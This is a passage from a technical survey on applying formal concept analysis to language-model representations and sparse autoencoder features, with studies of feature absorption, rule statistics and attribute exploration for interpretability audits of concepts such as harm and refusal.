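where both sums run over all attributes m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns A's projection into a value between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in B.

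Take two attributes, "has feathers" and "hunts", and the invented profiles (1, 0) for bird and (0.6, 0.8) for eagle. The weights from bird are 1.313 and 0.693, and eagle's values are 0.646 and 0.690, so

Inclusion(eagle ⊑ bird) = (1.313 × 0.646 + 0.693 × 0.690) ÷ 2.006 ≈ 0.66.

The reverse, bird under eagle, gives 0.61. The two scores are in the right order, but they are hard to interpret as degrees. Bird falls under itself only to degree 0.65, which is lower than the score for eagle under bird. Since no projection in a profile of length 1 can exceed 1, no score can exceed 0.73. With 100 attributes of equal strength, every projection would be 0.1 or −0.1, and every score would lie between 0.475 and 0.525. A yes-or-no answer then depends on a cut-off within that narrow range, and the paper doesn't specify one.

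The score also measures whether one named concept falls under another, not whether one attribute implies another. Eagle falls under bird if eagle's row has a cross everywhere bird's row does, whereas an implication such as "hunts → eats meat" compares columns. Both relations come from the same table, but Xiong tests only the row comparison, and neither study computes an implication basis.

Xiong also defines soft versions of the meet and join. The soft meet takes the lower of the two projections for each attribute. This looks backwards, because a concept below two others must have every attribute that either of them has, as the meet of chemistry and harm does in the six-prompt table. The examples also raise doubts, since the top candidates for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", and a pony is not a zebra. However, in a test on 200 pairs from each domain,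 the method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than the baselines did.

### Results in five domains

The objects come from WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "is a kind of". GPT-4o proposed attributes for each of five domains, such as "lays eggs" for animals, and labelled each object yes or no for every attribute in its domain. Xiong then tested LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on recovering these labels and on recovering which concept falls under which in WordNet. The table gives F1 in percent as a range over the three models. "Fitted" means the directions described above, and "mean" is a simpler baseline that uses average vectors.

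| Domain | Objects × attributes | Table, fitted | Table, mean | Order, fitted | Order, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 × 100 | 81.8 to 83.2 | 50.1 to 63.7 | 72.1 to 77.1 | 63.4 to 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 × 145 | 81.7 to 83.2 | 51.3 to 63.3 | 57.1 to 71.4 | 60.5 to 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 × 184 | 78.2 to 80.1 | 51.2 to 68.1 | 62.0 to 75.6 | 50.6 to 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 × 60 | 69.7 to 71.5 | 52.2 to 63.9 | 61.8 to 68.3 | 55.0 to 59.1 |
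| Cognition | 2,802 × 107 | 74.1 to 75.4 | 56.3 to 68.4 | 61.1 to 69.6 | 52.6 to 56.8 |

A random baseline scored 45 to 50 on the first task and 33 to 51 on the second. Two of its results on food have a precision of 25, a recall of 50 and an F1 of 33.3. A program that gave the same answer for every pair would get these numbers if half the pairs were positive and the scores were averaged over the yes and no classes. The other scores are probably averaged the same way, so an uninformative method would score about 50 rather than 0.

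The fitted directions beat the mean baseline in every comparison except Mistral on plants, where they scored 57.1 on the order and the baseline scored 60.5.

Recovering the order is harder partly because the table's order can differ from WordNet's. If "bird" has the attribute "can fly", a penguin, which lacks it, falls under "bird" in WordNet but not in the table. So even a perfect table would get some of these answers wrong.

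### A lattice always exists

The central theorem of Xiong's paper is that the concepts obtained from any such directions and thresholds form a complete lattice. The theorem is true but gives no evidence about language models, because the basic theorem of formal concept analysis guarantees a complete lattice for every table, including one built from random directions or filled in at random. Xiong acknowledges in the appendix that the result is standard once the table is fixed.

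The fitted directions recover GPT-4o's table and WordNet's order much better than chance. They could not do this on new objects if the models' vectors contained no information about the attributes. This result supports the claim that these models represent many attributes approximately linearly, but it doesn't show that the models compute with a lattice.

Park and colleagues had earlier reported that language models represent a broader concept at right angles to the refinement that leads to a narrower one, and represent categories as polytopes, many-sided shapes whose corners are the category's members. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raised a similar objection to these findings in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They argued that both are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and obtained similar results from random inputs.

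Nava and Wyart (2026) give a different explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. In their fitted curve, each further link between two words reduces the measure of co-occurrence by about 70%. They proved that this pattern makes the main directions of variation follow the hierarchy from coarse to fine, first separating plants from animals and then, for example, birds from fish. They observed this in word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. In both cases, the match with the theory was much better than with shuffled labels. A model built only from the fitted curve also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues had reported. Randomly chosen parent concepts did not,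 so the pattern is not entirely trivial.

Word statistics could explain part of Xiong's results in the same way. Fitting the same directions to word2vec vectors would help test this. If these recovered the order equally well, that would show that the hierarchy is present in ordinary text and that any model trained on text is likely to absorb it. The knowledge would still be real, and an auditor who wants to know whether a model represents a concept need not care how the model acquired it. But the lattice would be weaker evidence of a special mechanism for reasoning about concepts, and causal tests would still be needed to determine whether a model uses the relation.

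### Rules from the labels

GPT-4o's labels determine the directions, so they also influence the rules. If GPT-4o labels every animal that eats grass as eating plants, directions fitted to those labels will tend to reproduce the rule "eats grass → eats plants", regardless of how the model relates the two concepts. Similarly, an auditor whose examples of refusal all involve harmful requests may recover the rule "refusal → harmful" because of the choice of examples.

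In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points in general position under any labelling, including a random one. The food, events and cognition domains each have fewer objects than any of the three models has dimensions, so high scores on the objects used for fitting would mean little. Xiong mentions a training set but does not describe how the objects were divided. The scores are far from perfect, so the method evidently doesn't just memorize the labels, but the paper does not show how well the directions work on new objects.

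Shuffling the labels of each attribute and fitting again would show how well a direction can fit labels that have no real pattern. Labels from a second source would show which rules depend on GPT-4o. A baseline for the order could predict WordNet's links directly from GPT-4o's table, without using the model under study. If this did as well as the fitted directions, the labels alone could account for the result. WordNet's links did not come from GPT-4o, so the order is still a more independent test than the table.

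In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) build a lattice from the labelled attributes of image classes and use it to train a network's earlier layers on general attributes and its later layers on specific ones. Because the lattice is a training target, it is not evidence of what a network has learned on its own.

### Effect of the cell errors on exact rules

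In Xiong's results, Gemma-7B has a recall of 84.8% on the animal table. If this is the average of the recalls for yes and no, about 15% of cells are wrong when crosses and empty cells are weighted equally. The same calculation gives about 30% for Mistral-7B on events.

Suppose that a → b has no exceptions in a reference table of 1,000 objects, of which 200 have both attributes and 800 have neither, and that each cell is independently wrong with probability e. An object becomes an exception when it appears to have a but not b. This happens to an object with both attributes if only its b cell is wrong, and to an object with neither if only its a cell is wrong, so the probability is e(1 − e) for every object in the table.

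| Error rate | Expected exceptions | Confidence of a → b | Share of all objects with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 48 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 15% | 128 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 210 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

At an error rate of 15%, a perfect rule appears to fail for almost half of the objects that satisfy its premise. Even in a table of 20 objects, it would have only about a 7% chance of showing no exceptions. An exact implication basis computed from such a table would therefore omit most of the real rules with substantial support. A partial implication might still be visible at 15%, because b is about twice as common among objects with a as it is overall. At 30%, b appears in 45% of objects with a and 38% of all objects, a difference an auditor could easily overlook.

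The actual effect of these errors may be smaller. Both cells for an object depend on the same vector, so an object with a misplaced vector may lose both crosses, which creates no exception. Some of the errors may also be GPT-4o's rather than the model's. But these error rates are averages, so a rule about one badly separated attribute could be affected more.

### Deception and hazardous chemistry

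The attributes that matter in an audit are often abstract. Whether a statement is deceptive, for example, depends on how it relates to what the speaker believes, so deceptiveness is more like the attributes in the events and cognition domains than like having fur. Recovery of the table was weaker in those domains, with F1 between 70% and 75%, compared with 78% to 83% for animals, plants and food. Xiong suggests that abstract attributes depend more on the situation and that models encode them less directly.

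Among LLaMA-3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did slightly better in the physical domains, and the gains were much larger in the abstract domains. This is encouraging for audits of current leading models, though Xiong tested no models of that scale.

A more serious obstacle is that the rows are words without context. A direction that separated "lie" and "fraud" from "apology" and "promise" would show that the model represents what deception is, but not that it detects deception in a particular conversation, let alone in its own reply. To show that, the auditor needs rows that are prompts or replies, reliably labeled as deceptive or not. Refusal is a property of the model's response, so it does not apply to a word such as "acid".

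Hazardous chemistry looks more promising, because "toxic" and "explosive" are properties of substances much as "lays eggs" is a property of animals. But Xiong did not test any specialist fields like this one. In Xiong and Staab's study, ordinary BERT failed on diseases, which shows how much can depend on the training text. Current models were trained on far more chemistry than BERT was on medicine, so they may not fail in the same way. If a "toxic" direction scored badly, an auditor could not conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, because the labels might be wrong or the model might represent toxicity in a way that no single direction captures.

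## Lattices over sparse autoencoder features

Unlike fitted directions, the columns a sparse autoencoder learns need no labels. They may include concepts nobody asked about, but somebody has to work out which concept each column matches. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, is the closest existing test of formal concept analysis on such columns in a language model. The test uses the spelling of words, so every input has an undisputed label.

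### The closure of a human concept

Each SAE feature has a score, which is a linear function of the model's activations plus a constant. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active when its score is positive. In a Top-K SAE, the score must also be among the K highest for that input. L₀ is the average number of active features per input, so a lower L₀ means a sparser SAE.

Zhang and colleagues build a formal context whose objects are tokens (words or pieces of words) and whose attributes are SAE features, with a cross wherever a feature is active on a token. A human concept C, such as "starts with s", is a set of tokens, and C′ is the set of features active on all of them. The closure C″, which here starts from objects instead of attributes, is the smallest set containing C that a conjunction of features can pick out. If C″ contains tokens outside C, no conjunction of features separates them from C.

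Whether suitable features could exist depends on geometry. For example, suppose five inputs lie in a plane, with the concept at the centre and the other four around it, and two ReLU features have the scores 1 − x − y and 1 + x + y.

| Input | First score | Second score | Both active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the concept | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (2, 0) | −1 | 3 | no |
| (0, 2) | −1 | 3 | no |
| (−2, 0) | 3 | −1 | no |
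| (0, −2) | 3 | −1 | no |

The two features together isolate the centre, though neither does alone. No single ReLU feature could isolate it, because the centre lies midway between (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so its score is the average of the scores at those two points. If those two scores are zero or negative, the centre's score is too.

If the concept is the four outer inputs, any ReLU feature active on all four also has a positive score at the centre, so every conjunction that covers the concept includes the centre. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, some conjunction of ReLU features can isolate a concept if and only if the concept's convex hull, meaning its points and everything between them, contains no other input. If there are infinitely many inputs, the others must also not come arbitrarily close to the hull. A single feature can be enough only if the concept's convex hull does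 not meet the convex hull of all other inputs. The theorem doesn't cover Top-K SAEs, where competition between features can give a single feature an irregular region.

If the condition holds, suitable features could exist, but training may not find them. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the best combinations of SAE features reached an F1 of 0.897 for Top-K and 0.752 for ReLU. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same representations reached about 0.998 on the images used to fit it. The comparison is tilted towards the classifier, but it suggests that an SAE can miss distinctions in its input.

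Geometry can also produce a meaningless hierarchy. In a simulation with twelve overlapping clusters in a plane, none of which was a subcategory of another, the closure of an inner cluster contained 92% to 95% of its outer neighbour, while the closure of the outer neighbour contained 70% to 73% of the inner cluster. This is probably because the region where a ReLU feature is active has no outer edge, so a feature that is active on an inner cluster is often also active on whatever lies beyond it.

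### Finding a letter among the features

For the language model, Zhang and colleagues used the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They placed each token after two lines of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and took the activations at its position after layer 12. The 36 SAEs were ReLU and Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and six levels of sparsity for each size. A linear classifier trained on the activations identified the first letter of 95.8% of test tokens. The model therefore represents the letter, so if the lattice doesn't show it, the cause is mostly the features or how the analyst reads them.

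The exact closure is useless here because a single inactive token removes a feature from C′. For 96% of the nested concept pairs in the study, no usable feature was active on every token of the larger concept. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a feature as covering a concept if it is active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens.

The classical reading then takes all features that cover the letter and keeps the tokens on which they are all active. This intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's own tokens in 84% of cases with Top-K SAEs and in 99% of cases with ReLU SAEs. In an exact context, every covering feature is active on all of the letter's tokens, so the intersection keeps them all. When each feature may miss some tokens, the intersection can lose many more than any single feature does. For example, four features that are each active on 90% of a letter's tokens, with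 independent gaps, are jointly active on only 66% of them. Very broad features make this worse, because they cover nearly every letter and each removes a few tokens.

The alternative is to use only the covering feature that is active on the fewest tokens, and to take those tokens as the letter's node. This reduces the share of lost letters to 3% or 4%, but it gives up the conjunctions that made the lattice attractive. It also no longer guarantees that a narrower concept's node lies within a broader one's. Exact closures preserve order, so the closure of "starts with st" always lies within the closure of "starts with s", but the smallest covering features for the two need not be nested. In the simulated clusters, where concepts often need several boundaries, the intersection separated more concepts than the single feature did.

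Even with the better reading, few nodes match their letter. In 61% of the 936 combinations of an SAE and a letter, the node contained less than 70% of each other letter's tokens. In only 5% did the node also have at least 70% of its own tokens starting with the right letter (9% for Top-K and 2% for ReLU). The typical node contained almost all of its letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as that set. The node for b, for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox".

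Most of these features seem to detect a letter near the start of a token rather than at the start. Each letter's node contained 25% to 90% of the tokens with that letter only in second place, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither of the first two places. Choosing the feature with the best F1 for each letter, instead of the smallest covering feature, still gave a match in 5% of cases.

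Scores for verbal descriptions hid the problem because they came from a sample with fixed numbers of tokens from each group, which did not penalize broad descriptions enough. A language model's description of the node for b scored 0.93 on this sample of held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. An auditor who names a column "starts with b" would therefore put a false name into every rule that includes that column.

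### Nested concepts that merge or separate

Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so a faithful lattice should have a node for "st" below the node for "s". Zhang and colleagues tested 1,614 nested pairs in each of the 36 SAEs, or 58,104 cases. Most pairs were prefixes, and some were lists of words, such as weekdays within "time". As a control, they replaced the smaller concept in each pair with an equally sized random subset of the larger one.

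| Pair | Strictly nested | Merged | Not nested | Larger concept has no usable node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Prefix in letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random subset of letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in group | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random subset of group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

In the few remaining cases, the order was reversed. Merged pairs share a node. In one Top-K SAE with 4,000 features, for example, the smallest feature covering "wa" was the feature for w. The SAE has no narrower feature for the prefix, so the prefix and its letter merge. Random subsets usually merge for the same reason.

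Pairs that are not nested are more surprising, and the control shows they are not an artefact of small sets. In the same SAE, the prefix "tw" had the same node as w, because tokens with w in second place activate the feature for w, which is active on fewer tokens than the feature for t. Only 6% of the node of w lies in the node of t. The prefix has two parents in the SAE, whereas human spelling places it only under t. Weekdays and months had their own features, but these usually lay outside the node for "time".

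### Rules that hold for half of the cases

The same study reports much higher success for implications. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues chose as the parent the feature whose direction best matches the classifier's direction for that letter. They then tested rules of the form "child concept → parent", such as "starts with st → the s feature is active". They also counted any other feature as a child if at least half of its tokens start with the letter, and measured how often the parent is active when a child is.

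| SAE | L₀ | Share of "child concept → parent" rules that hold | Parent active, given an active child feature | Letters on which one parent is active at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 features | 40 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 40 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 160 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 640 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 8.9 |
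| ReLU, 65,000 features | 187 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.9 |

These shares are compatible with the 0.8% above because the two tests have different criteria. A rule counts as holding if the parent is active on at least half of the child concept's tokens, which makes it a partial implication with a minimum confidence of 0.5. The child needs no separate feature because the premise is a human label, so the prefix "wa" can satisfy "wa → w" even though its node has merged with that of w. Strict nesting requires two different nodes, with at least 70% of the smaller one inside the larger one.

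A high share of valid rules can also come from a feature that is active almost everywhere. At an L₀ of 640, 93% of the rules hold, but the average parent feature is active on at least half of the tokens starting with each of about nine different letters. If the s feature is also active on most tokens that start with b, the rule "st → s" reveals little about how the model relates the two. Each rule needs a comparison with how often its conclusion is true on inputs unrelated to its premise.

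The fourth column comes closest to a rule between two features. Its values are average confidences, all below 1. The definition of a child feature may explain some of the shortfall, because it allows up to half of the child's tokens to lie outside the letter, and a perfect feature for the letter would be inactive on those tokens.

Only the dictionary size changes between the first two rows, yet the share of valid rules falls from 0.99 to 0.62. In the next two, only L₀ changes, and the confidence rises from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The language model is the same throughout. A rule about SAE features therefore depends on both the model and the SAE, and an audit report should name the SAE's type, size and L₀ alongside the rule.

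Dictionary size has an effect partly because of feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE often corresponds to many narrow ones in a larger SAE. At an L₀ of 40, a letter feature's region in the small dictionary split into a median of 579 fragments in the large one, which together covered 75% of it. A concept lattice handles this badly because, like an implication, it has no "or". The smallest feature that contained 90% of the fragments' combined tokens was about eleven times as large as the combined set. An auditor who wants a single column for "any of these fragments" may find only one that is far too broad.

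### Feature absorption as a failed implication

The low confidence at an L₀ of 40 is mainly due to feature absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains absorption with the rule "India implies Asia". An SAE may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India", because this takes fewer active features. The Asia feature is then inactive on a text about India, so the rule fails even though the model represents both facts.

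A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose that the parent and the child correspond to perpendicular directions p and c of length 1, and that an input with both concepts is p + c. One feature per direction needs a total activation of 2. If the child's feature points along c + δp instead, it already supplies part of the parent, and the total is

√(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ.

This falls from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1, where the parent's feature is inactive. The reconstructed input is p + c in every case. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the term, proves that greater absorption lowers the sparsity penalty in such a setting, as long as the child sometimes occurs.

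Pressure towards sparsity can also cause features to merge. *HiPACE* (2026) compares k active child features with one parent feature that replaces them. The children reproduce the input exactly, so their loss is λk, where λ is the penalty for each active feature. The parent's loss is λ plus an error of α²k, where α measures how far each child differs from the parent. The parent has the lower loss when λ(k − 1) > α²k. *HiPACE* also distinguishes three meanings of "absorption" in the literature, so absorption rates from different papers may not be comparable.

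Zhang and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the linear classifier got its letter right, no parent feature was active, and some other active feature carried the letter's direction. The absorption rate was 22% to 32% in the largest Top-K SAEs at an L₀ of 20 to 40, and at most 2.4% in every Top-K SAE with an L₀ of 160 or more. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also concludes, from a standard benchmark, that low L₀ goes with high absorption. The sparsest ReLU SAEs had little absorption because they had no feature for the letter, so a low rate is not always a good sign.

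A rule can fail because of both absorption and a mislabeled feature. In a Top-K SAE with 4,000 features, the s feature missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature detects "st" anywhere in a token, including in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with s. An auditor who had labeled it "starts with st" would see a broken implication, but a token can contain "st" without starting with s.

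The study found 7,067 absorbing features. Almost all were incomparable with their parents, meaning that neither feature's tokens lay mostly within the other's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two independent concepts rather than a child taking over from its parent. The lattice positions alone don't establish this, because a true child that had fully absorbed its parent would never be active together with it, so the two would also be incomparable. Better evidence is that about half of the absorbing features' tokens lie outside the letter.

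In Top-K SAEs, the missing information is often still available in the scores just before the final selection. At K = 20, the parent's score was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a child was active, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature, but it was not among the K highest. An analyst could fill the column from these scores instead of the final activations, but this would produce many more crosses and require a new choice of threshold.

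Another option is to train a Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries of increasing size, so the first few features have to reconstruct the input on their own. In a toy model from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the ordinary SAE's parent feature was inactive whenever its child features were active, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent feature stayed active.

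### Inclusions that are not "kind of" relations

A rule that holds between two features may not mean that one concept is a kind of the other. Zhang and colleagues put 269,580 features from all 36 SAEs into one order and linked each to an upper feature, the smallest one containing at least 70% of the lower feature's tokens. A language model then wrote a short description of each. A pair passed the test if the upper description fitted the lower feature's held-out tokens but the lower description did not fit the rest of the upper feature's tokens.

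| Share of tokens on which the upper feature is active | Pairs tested | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Above 10% | 37 | 3% |

The features for Reuters and CNN, for example, both lay below one for news media. No pair passed when the upper feature was replaced by another of the same size, so size alone does not explain the 70%. But 87% of the lower features had an upper feature in the widest group. Combining these figures suggests that only about 7% to 12% of all such inclusions are "kind of" relations. The samples are small, but the groups differ enough for the distinction to be useful. A rule whose conclusion is a specific feature deserves much more attention than one whose conclusion is active on a tenth of all inputs.

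Conjunctions of two features can also have a clear meaning. Of 120 pairs that were active together far more often than chance, 31% had an overlap that fitted a short description well. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs of sorting and arranging, and both were active on verbs such as "insert" and "delete". A rule with two features in its premise, such as ch → r in the six-prompt example, can therefore be about a real concept that neither feature represents alone.

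The tokens on which one feature was active without the other were much harder to describe, and on average their descriptions did no better than chance. This is a problem for audits because the exceptions to a rule are sets of this kind. "Harm without refusal" may be the most important set in the table, but a description generated from its members may be worthless, so it is safer to read the individual prompts.

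### Co-occurrence in other studies

Other groups have studied which SAE features activate together, but have not computed lattices. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted joint activations in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with the counts expected if features were independent. Many pairs occurred together much less often than expected, and some much more often. The excess shrank as the SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 features, which is further evidence that relationships between features depend on the SAE's size.

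The absence of joint activations is weak evidence that two features exclude each other. If two independent features are each active on one token in 10,000, the expected number of joint activations in the GPT-2 sample of roughly two million tokens is only about 0.02. Almost all such pairs would therefore look mutually exclusive.

Clarke and colleagues then grouped the features into clusters, some of which lacked expected members. One cluster in Gemma-2-2B contained features for the number words from "two" to "ten", but not the feature for "one", which rarely occurred together with the others. They suggest that absorption may explain its absence. A cluster for months lacked May. Another cluster had a feature for each day of the week plus one that looked like a second feature for Tuesday. An auditor who saw only that extra feature's examples would have misnamed it, because in combination with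 the others it marked days written without a space before them.

Most measures of co-occurrence are symmetric, so they can't show the direction of an implication. Clarke and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If feature a is active on 100 tokens and feature b is active on the same 100 plus 900 others, a → b has confidence 1, but the Jaccard similarity is 0.1. A graph that drops links with low similarity could omit the rule.

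The studies also differ in their choice of rows. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) counts features as occurring together if both are active within the same block of 256 tokens. With each of its five similarity measures, features for code and mathematics formed a group that also lay close together in the space of activations. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses sentences as rows, with a separate threshold for each feature. As with neurons, more features count as active together when rows are longer, so a rule can hold for one choice of row and fail for another.

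*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct measure of implication, but it studies images. It compared six types of SAE and linked features by how often a parent was active when its child was. Most of the resulting hierarchies had only two levels. Some links followed appearance or wording rather than meaning. For example, angels came under birds, probably because of their wings, and billiards tables shared the parent "pool" with swimming pools.

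One type of SAE in that comparison builds the hierarchy into its design, so child features are consistently active together with their parents. But its features were hard to interpret, and the children were often more abstract than the parents. A valid implication in this case is evidence about the SAE's design, not about the model. Another type, whose training discourages similar features from being active together, produced no hierarchy for two of the three image encoders. The main trends were similar for all three encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attributed the difficulties to how the SAEs were trained.

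They also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. A table with a threshold at zero would not show this. With a higher threshold, the parent's cross could disappear where the child is strongest.

Strongly linked concepts may also be the hardest for an SAE to learn. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that its training method recovered synthetic features only if their co-occurrence stayed below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. An entailment is an extreme case of co-occurrence. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features also break SAEs that are too narrow.

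Whole rows may be unreliable too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that the set of active features did not change correspondingly. If a slight rewording replaces many crosses while a real change of meaning replaces few, concepts built from shared crosses will not group inputs by meaning.

### Misreading a lattice about harm and refusal

Absorption could mislead a safety audit, as the six-prompt example shows. Refusal always comes with harm there, just as "st" always comes with "s", so an SAE could activate fewer features by including the harm direction in the refusal feature. The harm feature would then be inactive on prompts 2 and 3 and active only on prompt 6, the burglary story. The rule r → h would disappear, and the harm and refusal features would never be active together. A new rule, h → f, would hold with one supporting prompt.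 An auditor could conclude that the model refuses without recognizing harm and recognizes harm only in fiction, although the model has not changed.

Merged nodes can lead to the opposite mistake, which is reporting that the model does not distinguish two concepts when it does. If the smallest feature covering the harmful prompts were also the smallest one covering the refused prompts, the lattice would have one node for both harm and refusal. In the letter experiment, nodes merged even though a linear classifier could read the first letter from the same activations. Before reporting a merger, an auditor should train such a classifier to separate harmful prompts that were refused from those that were not. If it succeeds on new prompts, the missing distinction is a limitation of the SAE.

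Letters are a convenient test because their labels are exact and the nesting is certain, but they are not safety concepts. Zhang and colleagues used single tokens in one fixed prompt, at one layer of a model with about two billion parameters. Harm depends on context, and people disagree about where it begins. Categories such as poisons within hazardous substances may behave more like weekdays within "time", where 12% of pairs were strictly nested and 60% were not nested at all. Testing this would require running labelled prompts through several SAEs of different sizes and sparsities.

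## Whether a rule holds beyond the inputs tested

An implication basis is complete for its table, meaning that it yields every rule the recorded inputs satisfy, but a new input may violate any of these rules. The fourth premise of the audit argument is that the rules also hold on inputs the auditor did not try. Statistics can give this premise limited support, and a deliberate search for counterexamples can test it.

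### What a number of supporting inputs can show

Suppose that n independent inputs satisfy a rule's premise and that all of them satisfy its conclusion as well. Let p be the rule's exception rate, meaning the share of all inputs with the premise that lack the conclusion. The probability of seeing no exception among n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the exception rate:

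1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Supporting inputs | Upper limit on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. In the six-prompt example, one prompt supports ch → r, so the rule could fail on up to 95% of harmful chemistry prompts. No prompt supports fhr → c, so there is no limit on how often that rule could fail.

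Only inputs that satisfy the rule's premise count as tests of it. If one prompt in a thousand is about poisons, an auditor needs about 300,000 random prompts to get 300 that test a rule about poisons. Writing prompts about poisons on purpose is much faster, but then the limit applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor writes. The inputs must also be independent, so 300 tokens from one conversation don't count as 300 inputs.

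The limit also assumes that the auditor chose the rule before looking at the data, but mining selects rules because they have no exceptions. Suppose 10,000 candidate rules each have 300 supporting inputs and a true exception rate of 1%. Each has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing no exception, so about 490 of these false rules would hold in the table.

A cautious correction for multiple candidate rules replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/m, where m is the number of rules that mining could have produced, even if the audit report includes only a few of them. An SAE with 16,000 features allows about two trillion rules with two features in the premise and one in the conclusion. With that many candidates, the limit for 300 supporting inputs rises from 1% to about 10%, and returning it to 1% requires about 3,100 supporting inputs.

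Splitting the prompts in two reduces the number of inputs needed. If an auditor mines rules from one half, picks 20 and tests them on the other half, the correction only has to cover those 20, and 300 fresh supporting inputs give a limit of 2%.

### Attribute exploration on the six prompts

Testing rules without support requires new inputs rather than better statistics. Attribute exploration is a systematic way to find them. It goes through the rules of the stem base one by one, usually in NextClosure order, and an expert confirms each rule or provides a counterexample. Confirmed rules go on a list, and counterexamples become new rows in the table. As Felde and Stumme explain, the expert has to state all the attributes of a counterexample, and each question has the largest conclusion that the examples so far allow.

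The six prompts lead to three questions:

1. Does r → h hold? Suppose the expert confirms it.
2. Does fhr → c hold? The expert presents a seventh prompt, which asks for a story that explains how to stalk a neighbour. Fiction, harm and refusal are active on it and chemistry is not, so the rule is false.
3. Does ch → r hold? Suppose the expert confirms this too.

The seventh prompt shrinks the basis to r → h and ch → r. It adds one concept to the lattice, with the intent fhr, so fiction and refusal no longer exclude each other. The number of valid implications falls from 127 to 111.

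A counterexample can also lead to a new question. If the expert had refuted ch → r with a chemistry prompt on which harm was active and refusal was not, the next question would have been whether cfh → r holds. No prompt in the table combines chemistry, fiction and harm, so the auditor would know to write one next.

When no questions remain, every valid rule follows from the confirmed ones, and the table contains a counterexample to every other rule. This guarantee requires an expert who is always right. The number of questions can also be exponential in the size of the final basis (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2018, *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*).

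### Searching for counterexamples instead of asking an expert

Nobody knows a model's activations well enough to say whether every input with one property has another, as a botanist can for plants. But the expert can also be a computer program, like the one Wollbold used to check rules about gene regulation against simulations and measurements. For a neural network, the program would search for inputs that refute the rule. To test r → h, it could run the model on prompts from a large collection, or change a prompt step by step to raise the refusal feature while lowering the harm feature.

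If the cells are correct, one prompt with refusal and without harm refutes the rule. Failing to find such a prompt doesn't confirm the rule, which would take a proof covering all inputs. A random search that finds no exceptions still gives the upper limit on the exception rate described above. A targeted search is more likely to find rare exceptions, but if it finds none, it gives no such limit because its prompts are not a random sample. It makes sense to run both searches and report their results separately.

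The auditor also has to decide in advance which inputs the rule should cover. A program that optimises prompts may find a counterexample to r → h that is a string of random characters no user would send. The rule would then be false as a claim about all possible strings, but it could still hold for ordinary requests in English.

*Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (Yang and Lee, 2026) tested language models as the expert. The objects were rare diseases that affect coordination, and the attributes were symptoms and other clinical findings. For each proposed rule, a small language model with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters read retrieved descriptions of diseases and looked for one that broke the rule. If it found none among at most ten candidates, the system accepted the rule. The reference was a curated table of 122 diseases and 160 attributes, which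 the models never saw.

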